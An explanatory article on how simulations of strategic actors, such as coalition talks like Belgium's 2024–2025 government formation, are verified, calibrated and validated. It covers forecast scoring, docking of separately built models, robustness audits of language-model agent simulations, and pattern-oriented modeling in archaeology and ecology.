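# Testing simulations of many strategic actors against real outcomes

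## What it means for a simulation of many actors to match reality

A simulation of strategic actors imitates a situation in which several actors, such as states, political parties or firms, pursue their own aims and make decisions that depend on one another's choices. Political scientists, military planners and negotiation trainers build such simulations of peace talks, international crises and the formation of governments. Some use human players, and others consist of equations or computer programs. In recent years, researchers have also had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, negotiate with each other. Anyone who wants to use the result has to ask whether it applies to the real case.

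Belgium's federal election of June 2024 left no party near a majority in the 150-seat chamber. The king asked Bart De Wever of the Flemish nationalist party N-VA to form a government, a role known as formateur. De Wever handed the task back in August 2024, resumed it, and offered to give it up again in November. The negotiating parties had fought over budget cuts, tax rises and pension reform, according to Reuters' *Belgium government installed, led by nationalist PM De Wever* (2025). Five parties reached a deal on 31 January 2025, as DW's *Belgium* (2025) reported, and De Wever took office as prime minister three days later, by Lory's (2025) count more than seven months after the vote.

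To simulate these talks, a researcher has to supply the parties, the number of seats each holds, what each wants and how badly, and the rules for who may make a proposal, what counts as agreement, and when the talks stop. One complete simulation of the talks, called a run, ends either in a coalition with a programme or in breakdown. Repeated runs end in different ways, which gives a distribution of outcomes.

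*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) describes a similar simulation of a smaller Belgian case, the formation of the 2019 Flemish government. The researchers used the parties' election manifestos to generate pairs of answers to voters' questions, one in the party's own voice and one neutral or hostile to it, and trained copies of a language model to prefer the partisan answer. During the talks, each party's model also looked up relevant passages of its manifesto. The largest party's model also served as formateur. It was instructed to act as a neutral broker and was given each party's Banzhaf index, which measures bargaining power by how often a party's seats turn a losing combination into a majority. After four rounds of drafting on each of 22 policy topics, the program produced a coalition agreement, which the researchers traced clause by clause to the manifestos.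 In three independent simulations, N-VA had the most influence on the text, ahead of the Christian democrats of CD&V and the liberals of Open Vld.

The researchers chose the negotiating parties beforehand, using the three that actually governed together. The simulation could therefore be tested on what those parties would agree to, but not on which parties would govern.

### Three families of simulation

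In human role-play, people receive a brief about the actor they represent, negotiate with the other players, and reach a decision that the researchers record. When forecasters use this decision as their prediction, they call the method simulated interaction. The players bring human judgment, including stubbornness and misunderstanding. Each run takes a group of people several hours, so studies rarely have many runs.

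Formal models write the actors' preferences and the rules of bargaining as mathematics and derive the outcome. In the most influential family of such models of government formation, one politician at a time makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gives whoever goes first a large advantage. De Marchi and Laver (2023) object in *The Governance Cycle in Parliamentary Democracies* that seasoned politicians do not wait for their turn to speak when the stakes are highest. They instead use an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate actors follow their own rules and the overall result emerges from their interaction. Their chapter *An Agent-Based Model of Government Formation and Survival* (2023) sets out the rules. A party leader first tests whether the party could govern alone without a majority, and looks for partners if it could not. Partners divide the ministries in proportion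 to their seats, a regularity known as Gamson's law. They trade concessions, each giving way on issues that matter more to the other. Several proposals can be under consideration at once, and often one of them would beat every rival in a head-to-head vote.

In the third family, each actor is an AI agent, meaning a large language model instructed to play that actor. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents bargain over individual sentences from party manifestos, rewording them until the other side accepted or the rounds ran out. These agents can handle the actual language of a deal, which equations cannot. But nobody wrote down the rules they follow, and a model's training data may include how the real talks ended, a problem known as leakage.

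The families overlap. De Marchi and Laver also built a version of their model in which the party leaders learned their strategies by trial and error (reinforcement learning). This version performed about as well as the one with hand-written rules, which they take as a sign that real politicians rely on good rules of thumb.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Researchers use three terms for checking a simulation, and swapping them causes much confusion. Verification means checking that the program does what its designer intended. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) separates whether the program is faithful to the model from whether the model is faithful to the data. A simulation of the Belgian talks that accepts 75 of 150 seats as a majority has a bug, even if its coalitions look sensible. Verification is harder with AI agents because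 part of the program is written instructions that the model may not follow. In early tests by Van Mulders and colleagues, an ordinary model in the formateur's role favored moderate parties even though it had been given the figures on bargaining power. The problem eased only when they gave the role to a party-trained model.

Calibration means adjusting a simulation until it fits known data. For example, a modeler who does not know how much party leaders care about ministries compared with policy can try different weights and keep the ones that best reproduce past governments. A good fit to those governments is then expected, because the modeler chose the weights to produce it.

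Validation checks a simulation against evidence about the real system that the modeler did not use to build or adjust it. In practice, modelers use the term more loosely. Iowa State University's *Empirical Validation and Verification*, a guide for agent-based modelers, lists both "descriptive output validation", which asks how well a model reproduces the data that went into it, and "predictive output validation", which uses data that the modeler held back or collected later. Only predictive validation is a real test of the model. Even held-back data become a weaker test if the modeler looks at the errors, changes the model and tests again on the same cases, because those cases have then helped shape the model.

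It is easy to build part of the real outcome into a simulation without noticing. Van Mulders and colleagues compared their simulated agreement with the real agreement of 2019, which is a fair test of the individual clauses. But they took their list of 22 topics from that same agreement, so the simulated parties could not choose the wrong topics, and a match in the topics covered is not evidence that the simulation is accurate.

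### The purpose sets the test

A simulation built for prediction has to forecast outcomes its builder does not yet know, and be right more often than some simpler method. Whether its mechanism resembles real bargaining is secondary. A simulation built for explanation needs a mechanism that resembles the real one, and a correct outcome is only weak evidence that it has one, since different mechanisms can produce the same result (equifinality). If the purpose is to explore possibilities, the runs have to include the outcomes that matter, though not necessarily at the right frequencies. A training simulation can produce outcomes that never occurred, as long as the trainee faces pressures and trade-offs like the real ones.

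Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, conclude that AI agents suit exploration and interactive training better than explanation or prediction, mainly because believable individuals do not guarantee an accurate collective result. They also warn that the training that makes chatbots helpful and harmless can stop them from acting out conflict. This warning weakens the case for exploration as well. The Belgian talks failed once and nearly failed again. Agents with a strong tendency to agree would seldom break off talks, so a researcher who used them to explore what might go wrong would underestimate the risk of failure.

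Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that researchers should use AI simulations to find and explain collective patterns, and should not make exact replication or prediction the main goal. They point to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which copied no particular city but showed how households following simple rules can end up in separate neighborhoods. They argue that pursuing an exact copy adds parameters and artificial assumptions until the model fits its data too closely for anyone to check it.

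They also have an empirical reason. Language models tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical responses and leaving out unusual ones. In one of their examples, players try to guess the number closest to two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 agents favored 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose the numbers in between much less often. A researcher could safely report that guesses cluster at those three values. A claim about what share of players picks each number would be unreliable, and an explanation of why one simulated player chose its number would have almost no support. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 AI simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with some evidence about real people. All 14 checked the average. Nine also checked the spread, and seven of those found less variety than among humans. These proportions are rough because the sample is small and consists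 of prominent papers.

This argument applies to populations, and five parties are too few to count as one. In a negotiation, the variation that matters is probably between runs. If every AI party leader always makes the most typical move, the runs will end much alike, and the simulation will make one outcome look nearly certain when the real talks could have gone several ways.

De Marchi and Laver hold almost the opposite view on prediction. They think the best test of a theory is whether it predicts, case by case, which government will form, because a modeler can adjust the many choices in a complex model until it fits. Much of the difference comes from the subject matter. Governments form often, in many countries, and anyone can see which parties are in them. Shifts in public opinion are harder to observe clearly, so the evidence there may support only claims about patterns.

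### Many runs, one history

Even when the purpose is clear and the data are fresh, it is hard to compare a thousand simulated endings of the Belgian talks with the one that happened. De Marchi and Laver face the same problem in their chapter *Empirical Analyses of Government Formation and Stability* (2023), where their model gives a probability for each possible government, "while only a single outcome can be observed".

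In land-use research, Brown, Page and colleagues simulated the spread of homes and shops across a landscape (*Path dependence and the validation of agent-based spatial models of land use*). Early arrivals settle partly by chance, shops follow them, and later arrivals follow the shops, so two runs from the same start can produce different towns. The team ran the model 30 times with identical settings, declared one run to be the "truth" and scored the model against it, as Brown describes in *The Challenges of Non-Stationarity Multi- and Equi-Finality in Validating Land Change Models*. Because the "truth" came from the model itself, the model described the process perfectly. In the simplest version, it still placed buildings correctly only 1.13 times as often as random placement would have, and only 1.05 times as often in the areas where runs differed. It did reproduce the general pattern of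 settlement well. Brown and colleagues conclude that a model which always matches the real map may be overfit, meaning tuned so closely to one case that it would fail on others.

Suppose that 60% of a simulation's runs end in coalition A, 30% in B and 10% in C, and that B then forms in reality. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, which is 1 for the coalition that formed and 0 for the others. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The simulation scores 0.6² + (0.3 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.86. Someone who knew nothing and gave each coalition one chance in three would have scored 0.67, which is better.

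The simulation may still have been exactly right. If the true chances were 60, 30 and 10%, B would form in three cases out of ten. The table compares the simulation with the equal guesses and with a forecaster who treats the most common outcome as certain.

| Coalition that forms | Simulation (60/30/10) | Equal guesses | All on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 2 |
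| C | 1.26 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Average over many cases, if the true chances are 60/30/10 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Over many cases, the correct distribution scores better than equal guesses, but it scores worse in the four cases out of ten where B or C forms. Its average advantage is 0.13 per case, with a standard deviation of about 0.36, so it takes roughly 30 independent cases for the advantage to reach two standard errors, the usual margin for distinguishing it from chance. With enough cases, one can also check more directly whether about 30% of the outcomes that the simulation gave a 30% chance occurred. Parliamentary elections provide enough cases for these tests, but nuclear crises are too rare, and a bad simulation could match the outcome of a single crisis by luck.

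The number of runs matters too. If a simulation's distribution is exactly right but a researcher runs it only three times, a coalition with a 30% chance of forming will appear in none of the runs about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

### Scores and baselines

Many studies use simpler scores than Brier's. One is exact-match accuracy, the share of cases in which the predicted outcome matches the real one. It is easy to understand but ignores how confident the forecast was. In the example above, coalition A is the most likely outcome in both the 60/30/10 forecast and the forecast that gives A a 100% probability, so both would have an exact-match accuracy of 60%, although only the first reflects the uncertainty.

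When a simulation predicts a quantity, such as how long talks last, researchers often report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between prediction and reality, whether the prediction was too high or too low. After the elections of June 2024, Belgium's federal government took 239 days to form, the Flemish government 113 and the Walloon government 36. A simulation that predicted 200, 100 and 50 days would have been off by 39, 13 and 14 days, so its mean absolute error would be 22 days.

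These numbers mean little without a baseline, a simple prediction method that the simulation must beat to be worth running. For example, Moghimifar and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort every statement in a party's manifesto by whether the real coalition agreement included it, partly included it or left it out. (Their record of the real outcomes therefore contains some machine error.) A baseline that always answers "left out" would be correct for 79% of the statements of Portugal's CDS – People's Party and 30% of those of Austria's Social Democrats. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be poor for the Portuguese party and very good for the Austrian one.

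Choosing the baseline takes judgment. Twelve parties won seats in Belgium's federal parliament in 2024, which makes 4,095 possible combinations, and any simulation that uses the seat counts will beat a random pick among those. De Marchi and Laver found no earlier model that predicted which government would form, so they compared theirs with a standard rule of thumb in their field, which is to expect a minimal winning coalition. Such a coalition would lose its majority if any member left. This is a fairer baseline, and the Belgian government fits the rule. Its five parties hold 82 seats, and without the smallest, which has 11, they would fall short of the 76 needed for a majority.

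Informed opinion is often harder to beat than any rule. On 21 June 2024, less than two weeks after the vote, De Wever publicly named the same five parties as the only logical government. A simulation run that summer would have deserved little credit for naming them too, unless it also predicted well in countries where the obvious coalition never formed.

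## Checking a simulation against itself and against other simulations

Many AI simulations are never compared with real outcomes. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, searched an academic database in March 2025 for studies in which several AI agents interact to imitate human social behavior. They selected 35 and recorded how each team had tried to show that its simulation was sound. The methods fall into five groups.

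| Method | Studies using it as main evidence | Studies using it as supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment by people or by an AI model | 12 | 2 |
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with data from real people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with another simulation | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

The main-evidence column adds up to more than 35 because some studies used more than one method as main evidence. Fifteen studies used only subjective checks, meaning someone judged that the results were plausible or loosely resembled familiar patterns, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. Most studies also relied on a single run. One person did all the sorting. The field has grown since the search, so the counts describe early practice.

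### Believability as a test

To test believability, researchers show raters a transcript and ask whether the behavior is plausible, or whether a human produced it. The raters may be experts (often the researchers themselves), paid online workers or another language model. Larooij and Törnberg object that using a language model is circular, and they cite evidence that such models favor their own output. Untrained people struggle to tell AI text from human text, so a pass from them means little. Studies comparing the two have found that AI agents write longer, more polite and more articulate messages than people do.

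In a negotiation, that difference affects strategy as well as style. A party leader who insults a rival or skips a meeting is making a strategic move, so a simulation whose agents never do such things leaves out part of how real leaders negotiate. Raters who read one smooth transcript at a time would probably not notice that no agent ever walks out.

Expert raters also know how history went, so they are likely to find the historical course believable and an equally possible alternative strange. This could have affected one of the reviewed studies, in which Hua and colleagues simulated the world wars with AI agents playing the countries and asked experts whether each country's actions fitted its national profile.

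Checking whether a simulation reproduces well-known patterns is the most common main method of validation, but it is open to leakage. A pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may come from published research in the model's training data.

Hua and colleagues also checked internal consistency. They gave the agents counterfactual information and revealed the countries' real names, then checked whether the outcomes changed as expected. Larooij and Törnberg classify such checks as verification rather than validation.

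They link the scarcity of repeated runs to cost. In their example, 100 agents make 100,000 calls to a language model per run, which cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a more capable one. They estimate that a sweep of 1,000 runs with the more capable model would cost half a million dollars, but at $100 per run it would cost $100,000.

Negotiations are much cheaper to simulate because they have few actors. With five parties each speaking in four rounds on each of 22 topics, a run takes 440 calls. If each call takes in 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier discussion and produces 500, a run costs about $11 at the same prices for the more capable model. Thirty runs cost a little over $300, so cost is a poor reason to run a simulated negotiation only once.

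### Docking two simulations

Modelers were asking how to compare simulations long before AI agents existed. In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues tested whether two separately built programs gave equivalent results on the same problem. They called the procedure docking, after the joining of two different spacecraft in orbit.

One program was Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads among villages fixed on a square grid. Each village has five attributes, such as dress or language, and each attribute takes one of fifteen values. At every step the program picks a village, one of its neighbors and one attribute. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first copies the neighbor's value for an attribute on which they differ. Neighbors therefore influence each other more often the more values they share, and never if they share none.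 The run stops when every pair of neighbors is either identical or completely different, and the result is the number of separate cultural regions left. Axelrod's most surprising finding was that this number rises and then falls as the grid grows.

The other program was Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had built to study many social processes at once. Its agents look for sugar, trade, fight, reproduce and catch diseases. It had about 20,000 lines of code, compared with 1,500 for Axelrod's model.

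The four researchers first agreed on which of Axelrod's results Sugarscape had to reproduce and how close the match had to be. Epstein and Axtell then simplified Sugarscape by limiting the inhabitants' sight to the four adjacent cells, stopping them from moving and putting one on every cell. They gave the world edges; previously, inhabitants who left on one side reappeared on the other. They also made the number of attributes and values adjustable and replaced their own rule for cultural change with Axelrod's.

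The team made twelve comparisons, using ten runs of each program for nine and 40 runs for the other three. The results were statistically indistinguishable in eleven. In the twelfth, on a 20 by 20 grid, Axelrod's model left an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape left 9.23.

They traced the gap to a difference they had left in place because it looked too small to matter. Sugarscape goes through a shuffled list, so every inhabitant acts once before anyone acts again. Axelrod's program draws a village at random each time, so some villages act twice before others have acted. When Axtell switched Sugarscape to random drawing, its average rose to 14.8, and all twelve comparisons matched.

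This exercise produced three grades of equivalence. Numerical identity means that both programs produce the same numbers, which nobody should expect of programs that involve chance. Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests cannot distinguish the two sets of results. Relational equivalence means that the results vary in the same way. Sugarscape met this looser standard even before the correction, since it too had fewer regions on the 20 by 20 grid than on the 10 by 10 grid. Two simulations of Belgian coalition talks would be distributionally equivalent if each produced coalition A in about 60% of runs. They would be relationally equivalent if adding a party made the talks longer in both.

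Axtell and colleagues noticed a problem with their own statistics. The usual test checks for evidence against the assumption that two sets of results come from the same distribution. Such evidence is harder to find with fewer runs, so a careless researcher can "prove" that two simulations are equivalent by running them fewer times. The team suggested requiring the researcher to show instead that the difference is smaller than a stated limit. The problem is serious for AI simulations. With three runs of each program, the rank test that the team used for their small samples can never reach the usual 5% threshold, even if every result from one program is higher than every result from the other.

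Docking took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell about 37. Axelrod's written description left ambiguities that the teams had to meet to settle. Two months later, while preparing to write up the results, Axtell found another mismatch. Sugarscape changed the neighbor's culture, whereas Axelrod's program changed the active village's.

Docking the two programs let the team try a further experiment. When they let the inhabitants move around while keeping Axelrod's rule, the average number of cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1. Lasting diversity in Axelrod's model therefore depends on the villages staying put, an assumption a historian could question. The team did not regard docking as a substitute for checking a model against the real world, since two programs could match perfectly and both be wrong about villages.

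### Docking a model of civil violence

Military modelers took up docking because they had few alternatives. When the US Department of Defense turned to counterinsurgency, it lacked credible models of civilian populations, and many of its senior officials distrusted agent-based models, mainly because of concerns about validation. In response, *A demonstration of ABM validation techniques* docked Epstein's model of civil violence with other models.

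That model has citizens and police on a grid. *Epstein Civil Violence Model*, part of the documentation for the Mesa programming library, summarizes how they behave. Citizens differ in hardship and aversion to risk, but all face a government with the same legitimacy. Each citizen decides whether to rebel by weighing hardship and legitimacy against the perceived chance of arrest. As more people rebel, each one's chance of arrest falls, which can lead still more to join.

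Jaye and Burks (2013), in *Docking Two Models of Insurgency Growth*, compared a modified version of this model with equations from epidemiology, in which people catch rebellion like a disease, recover, and can catch it again. The results were similar for certain settings of the agent-based model, and Jaye and Burks count this as a form of validation.

The evidence is weaker than that label suggests. Agreement at some settings shows that the agent-based model can behave like the equations, which is a much looser result than eleven matches out of twelve. The two models also produce the same curve through different mechanisms, a situation called equifinality. In one, rebellion spreads by contagion, and in the other, it depends on a calculation of risk. A government would want to know which explanation is right, because the risk model gives it a reason to add police and the contagion model may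 not. To find out, a researcher would need other observed patterns that only one of the models reproduces, which is the idea behind pattern-oriented modeling.

### Changing one part of an AI simulation at a time

A researcher can dock a simulation of AI agents with a variant of itself, for example by replacing the language model with explicit rules. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes classic models, including Schelling's model of segregation, that its developers built twice, once with the original rule and once with a chain of prompts to a language model. The agents could observe and do the same things in both versions. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a narrower change to Schelling's model, in which one agent asks a language model to classify its neighbors while all the others follow the standard rule, so any shift in the results comes from that agent. Classic models make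 convenient tests because their behavior is well known, but for the same reason, a match may be partly due to leakage.

A simulated negotiation seldom has a rule-based version to compare it with, but the researcher can rerun it with another language model, a reworded prompt, a different speaking order or a new random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tried such changes in two simulations, with 30 runs per condition.

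In one of them, two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round, both choose in secret to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Ye and colleagues described each agent as a strategic player out to maximize its payoff, using plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted description than with the prose one.

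They also tested single agents against a program that always cooperates. Agents given the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents given the prose. This is the largest possible gap, since defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, so the agents given the table must have defected in practically every round and those given the prose in practically none. A researcher who had used only one format could have concluded that AI players are ruthless or that they are cooperative, depending on which format it was.

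The same change of format produced a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing how the agents saw the history of earlier rounds mostly moved cooperation by less than ten points. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to negotiations, which are much more complex than the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they show that a researcher cannot guess which details are harmless.

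In the other simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation interacted on a social network for 15 rounds. Connecting like-minded agents slightly more at the start raised the share of interaction within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Showing each agent ten posts at a time instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. Changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference.

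Ye and colleagues interpret a result that changes with the starting network differently from one that changes with the format of a description. Real networks differ in how much like-minded people cluster, so a result that depends on the starting network shows where the finding applies. If the result changes when a description is written as a bulleted list, it reveals an artifact, because the format has no counterpart in the real situation. In their audit procedure, researchers state the claim, list the changes to test and say beforehand which results would preserve the claim. After the tests, they classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. The audit requires the least effort for generating hypotheses, more for explaining a mechanism and the most for advising on policy.

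Speaking order is part of the situation if the formateur really opens every session of the Belgian talks. If the program instead goes through the parties alphabetically because that was easy to code, the order is arbitrary, and a result that depends on it is suspect. This kind of detail caused the mismatch between Sugarscape and Axelrod's model.

### A fuller protocol

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these checks to one result. It simulated competing AI developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of consumers. AI agents made the strategic decisions of the developers, the regulator and the investors, and fixed rules determined the rest. Keeping the tests secret brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on ten of the thirteen tests and moved them further away on three.

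To check this result, they replaced the AI agents with rule-based planners, and the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 tests. They also reran the simulation with models from two companies, but did only three runs per model. In a null condition, the tests were secret but scored the same way as in public. Each test's gap then widened in 40 to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. In the main experiment, the three gaps that widened did so in all ten runs. Finally, they scored the developers' abilities at the end of the rule-based runs under both the public and the secret weighting, which reproduced the direction of change on all 13 tests. Scoring the starting abilities instead gave the wrong direction on three tests, so the result depends on what the developers did during the run.

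Dave and colleagues point out that the AI and rule-based versions use the same scoring system, so the 12 out of 13 agreement between them cannot test that system. In the researchers' own analysis, the scoring accounts for 93 to 96% of the effect in the rule-based runs, so swapping the planners changed a part that contributed little to the result. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, which is about as much as these checks can support.

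### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between simulations is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a crisis can end in two ways and each of two simulations predicts the right one 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so when they agree they are right 84% of the time. When three such simulations agree, they are right 93% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, the same as one simulation alone.

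Simulations with AI agents are probably closer to the second case. Developers train their models on much the same public text, including the same histories and political science. They also train them to be helpful, which may make them agree too readily. Switching to another company's model probably won't remove that tendency, and rewording the prompt may not either. A simulation can therefore pass every robustness check and still be consistently wrong. Researchers have measured how closely AI models agree in crisis games, but those figures can't be used to judge accuracy without a human comparison.

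Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If a coalition forms in 80% of runs with one model and 20% with another, at least one of those figures is far from the real probability. The researcher can learn this without any data on real coalitions, but can't tell which figure is wrong. Axtell could find the cause of the 20 by 20 mismatch because both programs consisted of explicit rules, but nobody can read through a language model to find out why bullet points make it defect. The researcher can still limit the claim to results that hold in every version, or report the whole range.

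Changing one thing at a time can miss disagreement. Someone who tested the format of the descriptions only on DeepSeek V3.2 would have found a gap of one point and concluded that the format was harmless. For the Belgian talks, three models, three wordings and two speaking orders make 18 combinations. Running each one 30 times takes 540 runs and costs just under $6,000 at the prices above. Thirty runs per combination are more likely than not to reveal a fall from 60% to 30% in how often a coalition forms, but reliably detecting a ten-point difference takes nearly 400 runs per combination.

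## Matching several observed patterns at once

One real outcome is often too little evidence to choose between simulations that assume different causes. Peace talks can collapse because the parties distrust each other, because a deadline passes before they finish, or because a spoiler, someone who gains from continued conflict, wrecks the deal. A researcher could build a simulation around each cause, and all three might end without agreement in most runs. If the real talks collapsed, all three would match the outcome, so the match would not help identify the cause.

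This is equifinality, the same problem that left it unclear whether rebellion spreads by contagion or through a calculation of risk. In peace talks this matters in practice, because each cause calls for a different response. A mediator might bring in an outside guarantor if the cause is distrust, extend the deadline if it is time pressure, or protect the talks if it is a spoiler.

The three causes should leave different traces, though. The table gives plausible ones.

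| | Distrust | Deadline | Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers during the talks | Hardly move | Move late, with a gap remaining at the end | Converge, then stop suddenly |
| Main subject of dispute | Guarantees and who acts first | The terms themselves | An attack, leak or walkout |
| Effect of more time | Little | Talks often succeed | Depends on whether the spoiler can strike again |

If the real offers converged steadily until an attack, the simulation built around distrust has the right ending and the wrong history.

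### The procedure

Ecologists have the most practice with this problem, since many different mechanisms can make an animal population rise and fall. In *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) combined ecologists' methods into a general strategy. The strategy is to judge a simulation by whether it reproduces several patterns at once, where a pattern is any clear regularity in observations of the real system.

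The modeler starts by choosing patterns at different scales. For peace talks, these might be how a delegation reacts to a rejected offer, when concessions cluster, and how the length of talks varies across conflicts. The modeler also decides what counts as a match. In their review of the method, *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*, Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues (2021) often prefer an accepted range to a search for the single best fit, because the observations contain errors. The choice of patterns also affects what goes into the simulation, since a program that records only the final result cannot be tested on the timing of concessions.

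Next, the modeler builds rival versions of an uncertain process, tries each one in the full simulation, and rejects any that fails to reproduce a pattern. The modeler tests unknown numbers, such as how heavily a delegation discounts the other side's promises, in the same way, trying many combinations and keeping those that match every pattern. If none match, the simulation needs different rules. If several match, the modeler needs more patterns or has to report all the matching versions.

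Modelers then test the remaining versions of the model against patterns they did not use to fit it. Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, recommend patterns that the modelers preferably did not know about while building the model. Gallagher and colleagues describe a team that used data on one elephant population to set eleven unknown parameters, then tested the model on other family groups.

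A match is evidence for a simulation only if the pattern emerges from the simulated behavior. As plants in a crowded stand grow, some die and the rest get bigger, so that density and average size follow a characteristic line. A modeler can reproduce the line by writing its formula into the program, but then the match doesn't show anything about how plants compete. Similarly, if the instructions tell AI agents to make concessions in the last round, late concessions are no evidence that the simulation captures the effect of deadlines.

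### How much several patterns filter out

Suppose a wrong version of a simulation has a 30% chance of matching any one pattern by luck. If five patterns are independent, its chance of matching all five is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. Of 1,000 wrong versions, about 300 would match the first pattern, 90 the first two, 27 the first three, 8 the first four and 2 all five.

The right version can also fail, because of errors in the data and chance in the runs. If it matches each pattern 90% of the time, it passes all five 59% of the time. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 versions and one is right. On average, 2.4 wrong versions and 0.6 right ones pass, so a version that passes has only about a one-in-five chance of being right. Requiring five matches rules out most wrong versions, but a researcher who tries enough versions will still find wrong ones that pass. With AI agents, every rewording of a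 prompt counts as another version tried.

Correlated patterns rule out far fewer wrong versions of a simulation. The length of the talks, the number of meetings and the number of drafts all largely measure how long the parties kept negotiating. If a wrong version has a 30% chance of matching the first such pattern, and one that does has an 80% chance of matching each further one, about 12% of wrong versions match all five (0.3 × 0.8⁴). That is about fifty times as many as if the patterns were independent.

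Gallagher and colleagues call a pattern weak when many different models can produce it. Weak patterns are still useful if there are enough of them. For example, a wrong model with a 70% chance of matching each of four independent weak patterns has a 24% chance of matching all four, so together they are a slightly stricter test than one pattern it has a 30% chance of matching.

These calculations assume that the modeler fixes each version before comparing it with the patterns. If the modeler can adjust a separate number for each pattern, even a wrong version can match them all. In *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012) therefore prefer patterns that reflect different aspects of the same process to completely independent ones, because changing a number to improve one match can then spoil another. The useful patterns are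 those that only the right mechanism would link.

### Households in an Arizona valley

Epstein and Axtell, who built Sugarscape, later worked with archaeologists to simulate a real population. The Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, farmed Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona until about 1300. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year.

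In the simulation, each agent is a household of five that needs 800 kg of maize a year. A household whose stores and expected harvest fall short moves to the closest free plot that could feed it, and leaves the valley if it finds none. Daughters grow up and form new households.

An earlier version of the model produced far too many people, and every attempt to reduce the population made it collapse too soon. The team then let households differ in lifespan and fertility and made the size and variability of harvests adjustable, which gave them eight parameters to set. They chose the values that brought the simulated number of households closest to the archaeological estimates.

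The simulated population then rose and fell much like the real one, as expected after that fitting. Two other results are better evidence because the team had not fitted the model to them. The simulated settlements clustered along the borders between farming zones and shifted northward over the centuries, as the real ones did, although the match in exact locations varied from year to year.

The simulation did not reproduce the complete abandonment of the valley. Everyone left after 1300, but in the simulation the northern part could still have fed a smaller population. Axtell's team concluded that the environment alone did not empty the valley and that social reasons probably drew or drove the remaining people away. They also suggested that disease may have worsened the effects of hunger, or that too few people were left to keep the community's institutions going. The mismatch shows that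 the simulation is missing something, but the simulation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it includes none of them.

The match with the population curve was weaker evidence than it looked. In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler calculation, the number of households the valley could feed each year. The good fit depended on two numbers that adjust this carrying capacity, and simulating the households' behavior improved on the simple calculation only modestly. In the paper's best listed fit, the average harvest is 56% of its default level and the variance is 0.4 instead of 0.1.

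Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors*, changed the rule households use to choose a farm. In the original model, households considered only how close a plot was. Models in which they preferred better land, avoided the neighborhood of failed plots and wanted to live near others were significantly more accurate. The population curve is thus roughly compatible with households that choose the closest plot, households that want to live near others, and a calculation with no household decisions. Where people settled is a better test of the decisions because it depends directly on them.

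A coalition simulation that barely beats a baseline built on seat counts would leave the same doubt about whether its bargaining is realistic.

### Field voles

Topping and colleagues applied the procedure to an existing model of the field vole, a small rodent. Each simulated vole looks for a territory, mates, moves and dies on a detailed map. The team adjusted 17 numbers, and some of the rules, to match four sets of patterns:

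- the age and sex of voles that a researcher trapped in Finland in 1968
- population densities in different habitats and seasons, 22 figures in all
- the distances that voles moved in a Swedish trapping study
- population cycles lasting several years, which arise from the interaction between voles and predators.

The work took about 48,000 runs, some of which lasted 12 hours. Early on, the team fitted the Finnish data very well, but the same settings produced unacceptable densities in the other habitats. The main cause was the simulated risk of dying while moving to a new area. The team had modeled the Finnish site as a uniform block of good habitat. They replaced it with the actual landscape, reconstructed from Google Earth images and tourist descriptions of old woods and orchards, and began fitting again.

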